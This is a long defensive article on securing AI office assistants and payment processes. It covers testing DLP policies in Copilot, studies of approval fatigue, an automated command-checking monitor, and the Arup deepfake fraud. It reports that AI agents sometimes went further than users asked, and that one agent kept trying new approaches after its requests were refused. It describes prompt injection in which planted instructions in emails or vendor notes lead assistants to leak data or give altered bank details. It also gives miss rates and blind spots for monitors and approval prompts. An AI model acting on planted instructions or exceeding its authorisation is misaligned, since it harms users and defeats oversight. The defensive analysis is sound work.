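The same article describes a simple test. Its author sent an email labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. This was the correct result, as Microsoft had already fixed the fault by then. In such a test, Copilot may indicate that a labelled email exists, but it shouldn't reveal what the email contains.

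The 200-person firm could test its own controls in the same way. Each planted item needs a different invented name, so that the tester can tell which one got through:

| Planted item | Who asks Copilot about it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Email from a private address | Someone in finance | Copilot doesn't find it |
| Outside email that a colleague has forwarded | Someone in finance | Undocumented, so the test shows whether the policy covers it |
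| Attachment from an outside email, saved in OneDrive | Someone in finance | Undocumented, as above |
| Labelled emails in the inbox, Sent Items and Drafts | The person who owns the mailbox | Copilot reveals none of the contents |
| Labelled file in the finance folder | Someone in sales | Copilot neither uses the file nor mentions its title |

Bertram recommends asking Copilot the same question before turning on the policy. Without that comparison, a good result proves little, because Copilot might have missed the file in its search. Administrators can also try out a DLP policy for Copilot in simulation mode before enforcing it.

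The tester shouldn't rely on the administration portal to show when a policy has taken effect. According to Microsoft's documentation, changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. In *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, Redmond (2026) describes trying the policy for outside email. The portal showed that the settings had been distributed, but the block took days to work. If a company announces the protection on the day it creates the policy, it may be telling finance staff that the block works before it does.

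The firm should repeat the test after each change to the settings, and perhaps once a month, because an error in Microsoft's code can break a policy that used to work. It should also test each app its employees use, because the results may differ between apps.

Activity records can reveal problems between tests. Microsoft suggests looking for Copilot queries that touch restricted files, and planting "canary" documents that nobody has a reason to open and that raise an alert if opened. Microsoft says Defender can also list users and files it has flagged for suspected prompt injection in Copilot, provided the administrator has connected Defender to Office.

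The audit logs need testing too. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* reports that Copilot was criticized the previous September for a fault that allowed false audit logs. The tester can check for this by looking for the planted questions in the logs afterwards. If they are missing, a real theft might not be logged either.

### Equivalents in Google Workspace

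Gemini in Google Workspace also searches only what the employee can open, so old sharing links in Google Drive cause the same problem and need the same review. Administrators can block people from downloading, printing or copying a file, either directly or through a DLP rule, which also stops Gemini from using the file for those people. Google's filters scan email for malicious content, much as Defender's do.

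A company that wants an equivalent of Microsoft's policy on outside email can ask Google whether its edition has one. If not, the company could turn Gemini off for finance staff and executives, but they would also lose summaries of internal email.

### Will staff turn to other tools?

The main argument against these controls, and also against limits on tools, is that employees may use a personal chatbot account instead, and the company would have no record of what they paste into it.

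We have little direct evidence on how often this happens, and nobody appears to have compared the use of unapproved tools before and after a company restricted its assistant. The nearest evidence is expert opinion about the pressure to use AI. Nader Henein, an analyst at Gartner, told BBC News that organisations would normally switch off a new feature until they had worked out how to govern it, but hype about AI makes this almost impossible. Henein was talking about organisations, but the same pressure may well affect employees.

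Employees who can't use Copilot on an email or file may paste it into a personal AI account instead, and the damage would depend on what the company had blocked. Pasting in a supplier's email discloses that email, which may contain prices or personal details. But a personal account normally has no connection to the company's files, so an instruction planted in the email could expose little else. Pasting in a file labelled "Highly Confidential" may disclose exactly what the label was meant to protect. Blocking labelled files therefore carries the greater risk, and companies should keep the list of blocked labels short.

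Administrators can also tell employees what to do instead. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) explains that since autumn 2026 they have been able to choose where the link in Copilot's restriction message leads. The link could open a page that gives the company's reason for blocking the content, the approved tool employees may use, and a contact for exceptions. An employee who needs a summary in ten minutes is more likely to follow the rules if the page offers a quick alternative.

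Microsoft recommends blocking AI services that the company hasn't approved and monitoring traffic to them. This works only on devices and accounts the company manages, so it won't stop someone from photographing a screen with a private phone. The traffic records could still help show whether restricting Copilot leads employees to use outside AI services more, a question research hasn't answered. The 200-person firm could count visits to those services for a month before and a month after the restriction, and compare the 12 people under the policy with the rest. With only 12 people, a small change would mean little, but a sharp rise would be a good reason to ask them which tasks they can no longer do.

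## Approval prompts: a test with 1,053 people

Even a well-restricted assistant may need to reply to a supplier, share a specification or move a meeting. An approval prompt gives the employee a last chance to stop such an action, but only if they read it. After dozens of harmless prompts, people pay less attention to each one. Anthropic measured this effect, called approval fatigue, in a study published in August 2026.

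### What the testers approved

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, where Claude Code asked for permission before it ran commands. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured.

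Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the dangerous command. The automated check used in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). People refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check did equally well throughout.

Approval fatigue would explain why the refusal rate fell from 17 to 5 per cent, but not why it started so low. Even early in a session, about five in six people approved a command they should have refused. Showing people fewer prompts might therefore help without making them reliable at refusing such commands.

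### A person and the check together

A company might hope that employees would catch what the check misses. In this study they rarely did. People caught only six commands that the check had allowed, and the other numbers in this table follow from that:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

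Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone, and it requires a person to answer every prompt.

If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the check's mistakes, people would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands the check allowed. They refused six, so the commands the check missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

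A company could instead let the check handle routine actions and ask employees to approve only the few important ones. Employees might read those requests more carefully, or assume the check had already caught anything dangerous. Anthropic did not report testing this arrangement.

### What the check can judge

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check. A quick first pass checks each action that could do real damage, and a slower second pass rechecks whatever the first one flags. The check receives the user's requests and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the material Claude has read, so a planted instruction can't influence it directly.

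That version blocked about one in 250 harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

Office requests are often vague in the same way. An employee who writes "sort out this invoice with the supplier" has arguably authorised a reply, but probably not a promise to pay by Friday. The check also can't always identify where a detail came from, because it doesn't have access to what Claude has read. If an outgoing message contains a bank account number, Claude may have taken it from the company's records or from a stranger's email, but an employee can look it up.

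Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live computer systems themselves. Willison agrees that the check is better than constant prompts, but points out that it let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

### Would office staff do as badly?

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product that contains the check. No independent team appears to have repeated the study.

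The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so approving a strange command was a reasonable way to get on with paid work. People who could lose their own files would probably refuse more often. The fall during a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were the same throughout.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These users did have their own work at risk, but Anthropic hadn't assigned them to a mode at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

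The most important difference from office work is the content of the prompts. Programming commands can be hard to understand, even for the people who approve them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about AI agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

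A request like "Send this file to this address" is easier to judge, and people seem to handle such requests better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The prompts described each of the assistant's 18 actions in plain language, and seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

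People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven actions. Only a fifth of them allowed the assistant to announce the user's trip publicly, but more than a third let it read recent bank transactions. Most also approved an unrequested call to the airport, which would have done little harm. This is one reason the result can't be compared directly with the 13.6 per cent for dangerous commands. Another is that people may be more alert when more than a third of the actions are unwanted.

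A second group in Yan's experiment set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 66.8 per cent of the unwanted actions the assistant asked about, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group without rules.

The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the second group saw prompts only where they had chosen "ask", and all the late recruits joined that group. But choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, and many people then say yes. Participants reported feeling in control whichever system they used, so a company can't rely on a staff survey to find out whether its prompts work.

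### Fewer, larger decisions

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of prompts about single actions, according to Anthropic. Most commands are safe, so even a careful person would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

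Users' settings are stronger evidence that they dislike the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have either used the mode that skips all approvals or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals off.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for a whole task. People may think harder about one decision on a whole task than about dozens of decisions on its steps. A plan is also usually easier to read than a command, and users see it while they are still thinking about what they want.

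This doesn't prove that people would catch more dangerous actions in a plan. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and plans may deserve rejection more often than single commands. People who ask for plans may also be more careful than other users. A fair test would put a dangerous step into a plan, as Anthropic's study put a dangerous command into a prompt, and count how many people refused.

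A plan also can't cover what the assistant reads later. Suppose a purchasing employee approves a plan to read and answer a supplier's emails. If one email contains a planted instruction, the assistant will encounter it only after the approval, so it still has to ask before it sends anything. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a version of Claude's browser extension in which the user approves a plan that names the websites and the approach, and Claude asks again before it downloads a file or enters sensitive information.

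Employees can also watch the assistant work, which has mixed effects. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people to do eight web tasks alone and to supervise recordings of OpenAI's web agent, Operator, doing eight others. Each task contained a manipulative design, such as a preselected option. Supervision improved the results for ten of the 16 designs, made no difference for four and worsened them for two. People avoided the preselected option in 33.3 per cent of cases when alone and in 80.0 per cent when supervising.

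Participants often did this by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, without recognising the trick. They also followed the agent's path so closely that they noticed fewer manipulative designs overall. But when the agent explicitly asked for approval, such as before placing an order, they almost always examined the request. The groups were small, and watching a recording is less demanding than a day's work. Still, the results support asking people for approval at a few important moments instead of expecting them to watch everything.

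In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem grows with time, because supervising an AI agent weakens the attention and skills that supervision requires. For example, a purchasing employee who approves letters to suppliers but no longer writes any may forget which terms are normal. Among other remedies, they suggest letting people review related actions together, such as three messages about the same order. The paper draws on earlier research and doesn't test this remedy. Large batches could be risky, since one click might approve a bad message along with nine good ones.

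### What a prompt has to show

Sometimes nothing in an approval prompt looks wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The assistant follows an instruction planted in a vendor's note, copies individual invoice lines into a file, and asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is the right recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the invoice lines the user wanted to keep back.

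The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, covering email and calendars, documents and procurement. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
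| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may also have helped, but with 20 people per prompt, chance could explain the difference between the last two rows. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Office staff might do worse, because they would see unsafe requests much less often than these volunteers did.

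Many prompts show far less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval systems, found that most prompts in commercial products show only a command on a single line. For office work, a useful prompt would show:

- **The recipient:** the full address, with a warning if it is new or outside the company.
- **The attachment:** a way to open it, and the files from which the assistant made it.
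- **The amount:** the sum and the account, with any difference from the company's records.
- **The request:** the employee's original words, including any limits such as "totals only".
- **The consequence:** what will happen, and whether anyone can undo it.

These details should come from the software that carries out the action, because a planted instruction may have influenced the assistant's description. The employee should also see the whole message, because the text could contain an unwanted promise even if the recipient and attachment are correct.

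Software can use the same information to block some actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that tracked where the contents of each file came from. In 120 test runs with attacks, one small AI model carried out unsafe actions in 52 runs without the monitor and six with it. The monitor also reduced the number of legitimate tasks completed from 104 to 100 out of 120.

### What Copilot, Gemini and Claude ask before sending mail

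Copilot Cowork typically asks before it sends an email, posts in Teams, schedules a meeting or shares a document. The prompt includes a preview of the action, according to Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works*. Microsoft's *Use Cowork* adds that prompts for medium- and high-risk actions also show the risk level.

Employees can choose "Approve & Remember", which Microsoft says applies to the current conversation. This reduces interruptions, but an employee may approve a harmless first email and then see no prompt for a later one that needs attention. The list of actions that need approval can also have gaps. For example, Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval.

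Companies that build their own agents in Copilot Studio may get firmer control. Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026) describes a switch that would make an agent ask for human approval before using a particular tool, such as one for email or payments, regardless of the agent's instructions. Microsoft listed the feature as still in development on 1 September.

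Google promises less for Gemini Agent, which carries out multi-step tasks. *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* says that some tasks in the live browser "may require your confirmation". It also advises users not to schedule important or sensitive tasks, because users might be offline when Gemini does something unintended. An administrator can check whether Gemini asks for confirmation before sending email by having it send a harmless message to an outside address.

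When Anthropic let Claude send Gmail messages in August 2026, Claude asked for approval by default, 9to5Google reported. In October, Anthropic announced a move to auto mode, which is changing that default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, although the company's published tests cover only Claude Code.

Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that in auto mode Claude can send, reply to and forward email without asking, unless the automated check flags the action or the organisation requires approval. Employees used to a prompt before every email may therefore no longer get one. An app stays on manual approval if that was the employee's last choice there, and manual approval remains the default on most parts of the Enterprise plan.

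What happens also depends on the permission for the tool that sends email, as Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* sets out:

| Permission for sending email | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Needs approval | Claude asks | Claude sends unless the check flags the message |
| Always ask | Claude asks | Claude asks, and the employee's answer replaces the check |
| Always allow | Claude sends | Claude normally sends without a prompt or a check |
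| Blocked | Claude can't send | Claude can't send |

"Always ask" is still rolling out, so some companies may not have it yet. The employee's answer also replaces the automated check for that tool, so a company can't use both for the same tool. For outside email, asking the employee is better if the prompts are few and show the whole message. The employee knows what the supplier should see, while the check may not have information about where the content came from. Anthropic recommends reviewing Claude's work closely, or using manual approval, when it involves money, important files or messages in the user's name.

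Administrators shouldn't leave approval settings to individual employees. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes one setting that removes auto mode and another that only stops new tasks from starting in it, so employees can still switch to it during a task. Owners can also require members to give separate approval in each task for tools that write or send, which is the default. A test email will show whether the chosen settings produce the expected prompt.

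### Rules for an office assistant

A company can keep the number of prompts low by sorting actions according to the harm they could do:

| Action | What the assistant does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Searching and drafting | Works without asking, within its access limits | Administrator, in advance |
| Labelling mail or moving an internal meeting | Acts without asking, but offers an undo button | Employee, afterwards |
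| Routine email to an established outside contact | Shows the full address and text, then asks | Employee whose name is on the message |
| Email with a new recipient, attachment, price or commitment | Shows all the details listed above, then asks | Employee, after opening any attachment |
| Payment, change of bank details, password reset or release of confidential data | Prepares the work but can't complete it | An authorised second person, after separate-channel confirmation where someone has requested the action |

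The last group is too risky to depend on one click. Anthropic takes a similar approach in Claude's browser extension, which prohibits purchases, financial transactions and permanent deletions in every mode.

Yan suggests that after a user repeatedly approves messages to the same recipient, the assistant could offer to send future messages to that person without asking, while still asking about new recipients. Messages with attachments, prices or commitments should still need approval, because an attacker may control a familiar supplier's mailbox. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

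Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever approves an action should understand the work and gain nothing from the approval. For example, a buyer who wants to close an order before the end of the month can approve a question about delivery, but someone else should approve a change to the payment terms.

Employees also need to know what to do after they refuse. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one person described refusing several requests, but the agent kept trying a different approach, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. An employee in this situation should stop the task, and report it to the security team if nothing in their original request explains what the assistant was trying to do.

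Detailed prompts take longer to review. An employee who approves 15 outgoing emails a day would spend about 20 minutes a week on them at 16.3 seconds each, the time for the shortest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. With the detailed prompt, at 33.2 seconds each, the total would be about 42 minutes. Using the detailed prompt for only three of the 15 would reduce it to about 25 minutes. Real emails may take longer or shorter than the requests in the experiment, but limiting the detailed prompt to a few emails would still avoid most of the extra time.

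### Watching approval rates

Administrators can use activity records to see whether people still read the prompts. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* says Claude Cowork's records show whether a person or the software approved each action. Security teams can compare the approval rate with the number of prompts per employee and, if the records include it, the time taken to answer.

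A 97 per cent approval rate may be reasonable for routine email. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for patterns such as people answering faster while approving as often as before, or spending no more time on complicated requests than on simple ones. Either could mean that people have stopped reading the requests. Experience can also make people faster, so the security team should confirm the problem with a test.

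The paper recommends planting known errors and counting how many people catch them. A company could give employees a task in a test mailbox, where the assistant eventually asks to send a harmless file to the wrong address. If 10 of 40 people refused, the refusal rate would be 25 per cent, with a plausible range of about 14 to 40 per cent. That would be precise enough to show that the company can't rely on the prompt for anything important.

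Monitoring can make matters worse if managers use it to judge individuals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working towards the measure. Employees with a target for refusals could meet it by rejecting harmless emails. The security team should therefore report results by department. If a department does badly, the administrator can reduce the number of routine prompts, show more information in the important ones, or take away the assistant's permission to send.

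## Confirming payments through a separate channel: the Arup fraud

An approval prompt doesn't protect an employee who believes a false request, because the employee will approve it. High-stakes actions, which are costly or hard to undo, therefore need a check outside both the assistant and the email. In separate-channel confirmation, the employee checks the request with the supposed sender using contact details that didn't come from the request, such as a phone number already on file. The engineering firm Arup lost about HK$200 million in January 2024 because a false request was not checked this way.

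### Fifteen transfers in a week

In mid-January, an employee in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office received a phishing message, according to the South China Morning Post. It appeared to come from the chief financial officer at the UK head office and concerned confidential transactions. The secrecy made the employee suspicious at first, according to *How a deepfake CFO scammed a company out of $25M* in Becker's Hospital Review.

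The sender then invited the employee to a group video call, where the chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to be present. All of them were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. "Everyone [he saw] was fake," a police superintendent said, according to Chen and Magramo's *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call*. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) reports that the fraudsters made them from video and audio they found on YouTube.

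The call ended the employee's doubts, although nobody on it talked with him. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature, explains that the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance. The false chief financial officer spent most of it giving instructions and ended it in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. The fraudsters sent further orders by instant message. Within a week the employee had made 15 transfers, worth about US$25.6 million in total, to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud only when he contacted headquarters, and the police received a report on 29 January.

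Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. It told Construction Briefing that the fraud had not affected its finances or operations and that nobody had compromised its internal systems. An authorised employee made the payments, so the fraudsters didn't need to break into any systems.

Arup (2024) later reported losing £25.4 million, including associated costs, to "a fraud incident" in that financial year. The announcement doesn't name the Hong Kong case, but the dates fit. The transfers were worth about £20 million at the time, so dealing with the aftermath may have cost another £5 million. For comparison, the firm's pre-tax profit the following year was £45 million, according to the trade magazine Building. The magazine also reports that Arup now regards the incident as resolved.

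### Why the video call did not count as confirmation

The employee was right to doubt the message, but he relied on a meeting that its sender had arranged, so every face on the screen came from the same source as the email. A check is separate only if the employee chooses the channel used to make it.

A call to the chief financial officer before the first transfer, using the number in Arup's own directory, would very probably have stopped the fraud. Contact with headquarters did stop it, but a week too late. Even a call after the first transfer would have saved most of the money. If the 15 transfers were equal, each was worth about HK$13 million, so the call would have saved the other HK$187 million.

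Hong Kong police also advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, or to test them with questions. A question would probably have exposed the pre-recorded meeting used in the Arup fraud. But relying on questions is a poor rule for the future, because a live fake can answer them. In May 2024 an employee of another company spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a fake chief financial officer and was told to transfer almost HK$4 million.

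People are also bad at recognising fakes. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) puts their accuracy at 55 to 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Employees who confirm a payment through a channel they choose themselves don't have to judge how real a face looks.

### What the FBI's figures count

The Arup case is an extreme example of business email compromise (BEC). In this type of fraud, criminals take over or imitate an email account, phone number or online meeting in order to obtain a transfer of money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives these figures:

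| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Only investment fraud cost more in 2025. The figures come from complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) by companies and individuals, such as home buyers who sent their deposit to a fraudster posing as their lawyer. FBI analysts assign each complaint to one type of crime and remove duplicate losses where they can. The figures exclude victims who never complained, so the true total is probably higher.

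Only 135 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $30.3 million, about 1 per cent of the total. These figures are probably too low, because a victim may not know that AI wrote an email or produced a voice.

Deepfakes still appear to be much rarer than ordinary false emails. AFP, a US association of finance professionals, surveyed 465 people who manage company payments (AFP, 2026). Of the organisations that had faced payments fraud in 2025, 70 per cent named fraudulent email as a source and 7 per cent named a deepfake attempt. But AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes, Payments Fraud Is Only Getting More Sophisticated* reports that 40 per cent of respondents weren't sure whether they had encountered a deepfake. Companies should design their procedure mainly for an ordinary email giving new bank details, and the same procedure will cover a video call.

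### How an assistant makes the fraud easier to miss

An AI summary of an email about new bank details can omit the usual warning signs, such as a slightly altered sender's address or a thread that doesn't match the real correspondence. It can still include the account number, and perhaps the phone number the sender gave for questions. These details then look like the assistant's own information, as the false security alerts did in Copilot's and Gemini's summaries.

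An employee who calls that number reaches the fraudster. One company in AFP's survey made this mistake without any AI involved. A person posing as a client emailed new bank details, and the accounts staff confirmed them by calling the number in the email. Two accidents saved the company. Its system failed to save the new details, so the first payment went to the right account. The company sent a second payment when the fraudster demanded it, but the bank returned the money because the false account couldn't accept wire transfers.

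Asking the assistant for the supplier's phone number is no safer, because the most recent email that lists one may be the fraudulent email. The employee should open the supplier's record directly.

In 2024 the security researcher Michael Bargury showed that an email from an outsider, even if unopened, could make Copilot give altered bank details for a transfer, Futurism reported. It is unclear whether anyone has lost money because of an assistant's summary. The FBI's figures don't show whether a victim used an assistant, and its examples of AI in fraud concern tools that criminals use, such as voice cloning. A victim might also report only a false invoice, without knowing that an assistant's summary contributed to the fraud.

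### Which requests need a call

The same rule should apply whether a request arrives by email, in a summary, on Teams or in a video call. These are the high-stakes actions for which a typical office should require confirmation:

| Request | Who has to confirm it |
|---|---|
| New bank details for a supplier, or a refund to a different account | The supplier's established contact |
| New phone number or email address for a supplier | The same contact, through the old details |
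| New bank account for an employee's pay | The employee, on the number in the personnel record |
| Urgent, secret or unusual payment for an executive | The executive, on the number in the company directory |
| Password reset, or remote access to a computer | The account's owner, on the number in the company directory |
| Release of payroll, customer or bid data | The person who supposedly asked for it, and the manager responsible for the data |

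New bank details need a call even if the next invoice is small, because the company will use the same details for larger ones. An ordinary invoice to an account already on file doesn't need one. If the rule covered every payment, staff would soon stop following it.

### The call, step by step

Suppose the purchasing employee's summary mentions that the bracket supplier has changed banks. The company could handle it like this:

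1. **The employee stops.** They leave the supplier's record unchanged, open the original email and pass the request to a named person in finance.
2. **Finance finds the number.** It comes from the supplier's record or a signed contract, and it must be older than the request. If somebody changed the number in the past 90 days, finance uses the previous one, since a fraudster may have prepared the ground.
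3. **Somebody with no stake in the order makes the call.** This can be a colleague in finance, with a deputy during holidays.
4. **The caller asks open questions.** "Have you asked us to change anything?" is a good start. The supplier then reads out the new account number and the last four digits of the old one. If the caller read out the new number instead, a busy contact might agree without checking.
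5. **The caller records the result.** The entry includes the date and time, the number dialled and where it came from, the name of the person who answered, and what they confirmed.
6. **A second person releases the change** after reading that entry.

If the supplier knows nothing about a change, finance blocks it and tells the security team. Finance should also warn the supplier that a criminal may control its mailbox.

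Because a new supplier has no phone number on file, the person who negotiated the contract can provide one obtained at a meeting, or finance can call the main switchboard listed on the supplier's official website. Neither is as reliable as a number that has worked for years, so finance could send a small payment first and the rest after the supplier confirms by phone that it has arrived.

### When the request is urgent or comes from the top

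Employees should make the call even when a payment is urgent. Until the supplier confirms the new details, the company can hold the payment or send it to the old account. If the supplier has closed that account, the bank will normally return the money. AFP also advises companies to allow more time before paying and to examine emergency payments closely.

Differences in rank are harder to deal with. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the Hong Kong police, told The Standard that subordinates generally don't interrupt their supervisors, and that fraudsters leave the meeting quickly so that nobody asks for clarification. A junior employee can hardly be expected to challenge a chief financial officer on their own initiative.

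The chief executive should therefore announce the rule and say that it applies to executives too. Staff need to know that they will never be blamed for making the call, even if it delays a genuine deal. If the executive doesn't answer, the employee calls a named alternative, such as another director. If neither answers, the employee holds the payment.

Companies need a separate rule for secret payments, because the message to Arup's employee asked for a confidential transaction. A company can name one or two people, perhaps the head of legal affairs and the treasurer, with whom staff may always discuss a confidential payment. Any request to keep the payment secret from them too is then a reason to stop.

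A rule like this has worked against a deepfake. AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) describes a video call in which a false chief financial officer asked for an urgent payment by WhatsApp. The fraud failed because the company's "stop, think and ask" policy required further validation.

### Sixty-seven hours a year

Suppose a company receives 400 changes of bank details a year and each confirmation call takes ten minutes, including the time to record it. The calls would take about 67 hours a year and, at an assumed $50 an hour, cost about $3,300.

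The average BEC complaint to the FBI in 2025 involved a loss of about $123,000. The calls would pay for themselves if they prevented one such loss every 37 years. A few very large frauds pull up the average, so it is misleading for a small company. If the loss were $30,000, the calls would have to prevent one fraud every nine years to break even.

Ten minutes may also be too low, because contacts are often in meetings or on holiday. At 30 minutes per change, the company would spend 200 hours and $10,000 a year, and would break even if the calls prevented one average loss every 12 years. That is still reasonable for most companies that make large payments. The delay may annoy suppliers more than the calls burden staff, so companies could use their contracts to ask suppliers to announce a new account two weeks before they need it.

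### Cloned voices and hijacked phones

A cloned voice is dangerous mainly when the fraudster makes the call. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that somebody with very little technical skill can copy a voice. But the fraudster can't normally answer a call to the real person's phone. Finance staff should therefore never accept an incoming call as confirmation, even if the voice is familiar.

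Caller ID also can't confirm who is calling. In one of AFP's cases, a fraudster posed as a company's bank and appeared to call from the bank's real number. The company discovered the fraud by checking with the bank independently.

Calling back fails if a criminal can intercept the call. In a SIM swap, for example, a criminal persuades a mobile operator to move the victim's number to another device. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, far fewer than about BEC, with losses of $17.4 million. A criminal could also break into a supplier's phone system and redirect its calls.

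For large sums, finance can call two people at the supplier on different numbers, at least one of them a landline. The two companies can also agree a passcode in advance and never send it by email. In AFP's survey, 42 per cent of organisations used passcodes for wire transfers. Passcodes are practical with a few major suppliers but would be inconvenient with 400.

The call also can't expose a dishonest employee at the supplier who answers the phone and confirms a false account.

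### Do staff actually make the call?

In the same survey, 94 per cent of organisations said they verify transfer requests by calling a number from official records. Of those, 63 per cent rated the measure very effective, the highest share for any of the eight measures. The share for training employees to recognise fraudulent emails was 42 per cent.

These answers show what companies have adopted and how highly they rate it, but not how often staff make the call. The people who answered may also be responsible for the policy. In several of AFP's own cases, teams skipped the call or confirmed the request by email, sometimes in the same thread as the request. Another company paid $150,000 in three instalments after what looked like a routine request from a trusted supplier, and recovered $915.

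A survey by Trustpair was less reassuring: 13 per cent of the companies had no process for validating suppliers' bank accounts, according to Shapefin's *Trustpair report reveals AI-powered fraud accelerates*. Trustpair sells checks on bank accounts, so it has an interest in that result, but the survey is a reminder that AFP's respondents may not be typical.

Small lapses matter because fraudsters use urgent messages to make people skip steps. If staff skip the confirmation call for 5 per cent of 400 changes, 20 changes go through unconfirmed, and the fraudulent ones may well be among them.

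Administrators can make the call harder to skip by setting the payment software to reject new bank details until somebody has filled in the record of the call. People might still invent an entry, so a manager can pick 20 changes each quarter and compare their entries with the phone system's log, which takes perhaps an hour or two. The security team can also send finance a false request from a test supplier and see whether anyone changes the account.

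### Dual approval

Under dual approval, one person prepares a payment and another releases it. This protects against an employee who is dishonest or frightened of a superior. In AFP's survey, 94 per cent of organisations required senior staff to sign off transactions above a threshold, and 52 per cent of those rated this very effective.

The weakness of dual approval is that both approvers may rely on the same false information. A respondent described how a scammer took over a key supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which passed every approval step. Somebody had also entered the scammer's bank details before the treasury department could confirm them. Each approver saw an invoice that appeared to come from a known supplier, but none of them had spoken to the supplier.

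The second person should therefore check the record of the call as well as the invoice, and send the payment request back if the record is missing. This takes a minute or two and gives them evidence that doesn't depend on the invoice.

A fraudster who knows or guesses the approval threshold can stay below it by asking for several smaller payments. The company can prevent this by applying the threshold to the total paid to a new account over, say, 30 days. In a case like Arup's, the second or third transfer would then have needed another person's approval even if the first had not.

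### Checks by the bank

Some banks and specialist firms can check whether the name on a payment matches the holder of the account. The check takes seconds and needs no judgement from staff. If the bracket supplier's "new account" belongs to a private individual, the mismatch should stop the payment. In Finextra's *New treasury pro survey shows fraud's penetration into US financial services*, Chris Ward of the US bank Truist said that account verification services were helping against requests to change payment details. His remark is not independent evidence, because Truist sponsors AFP's survey and sells fraud protection.

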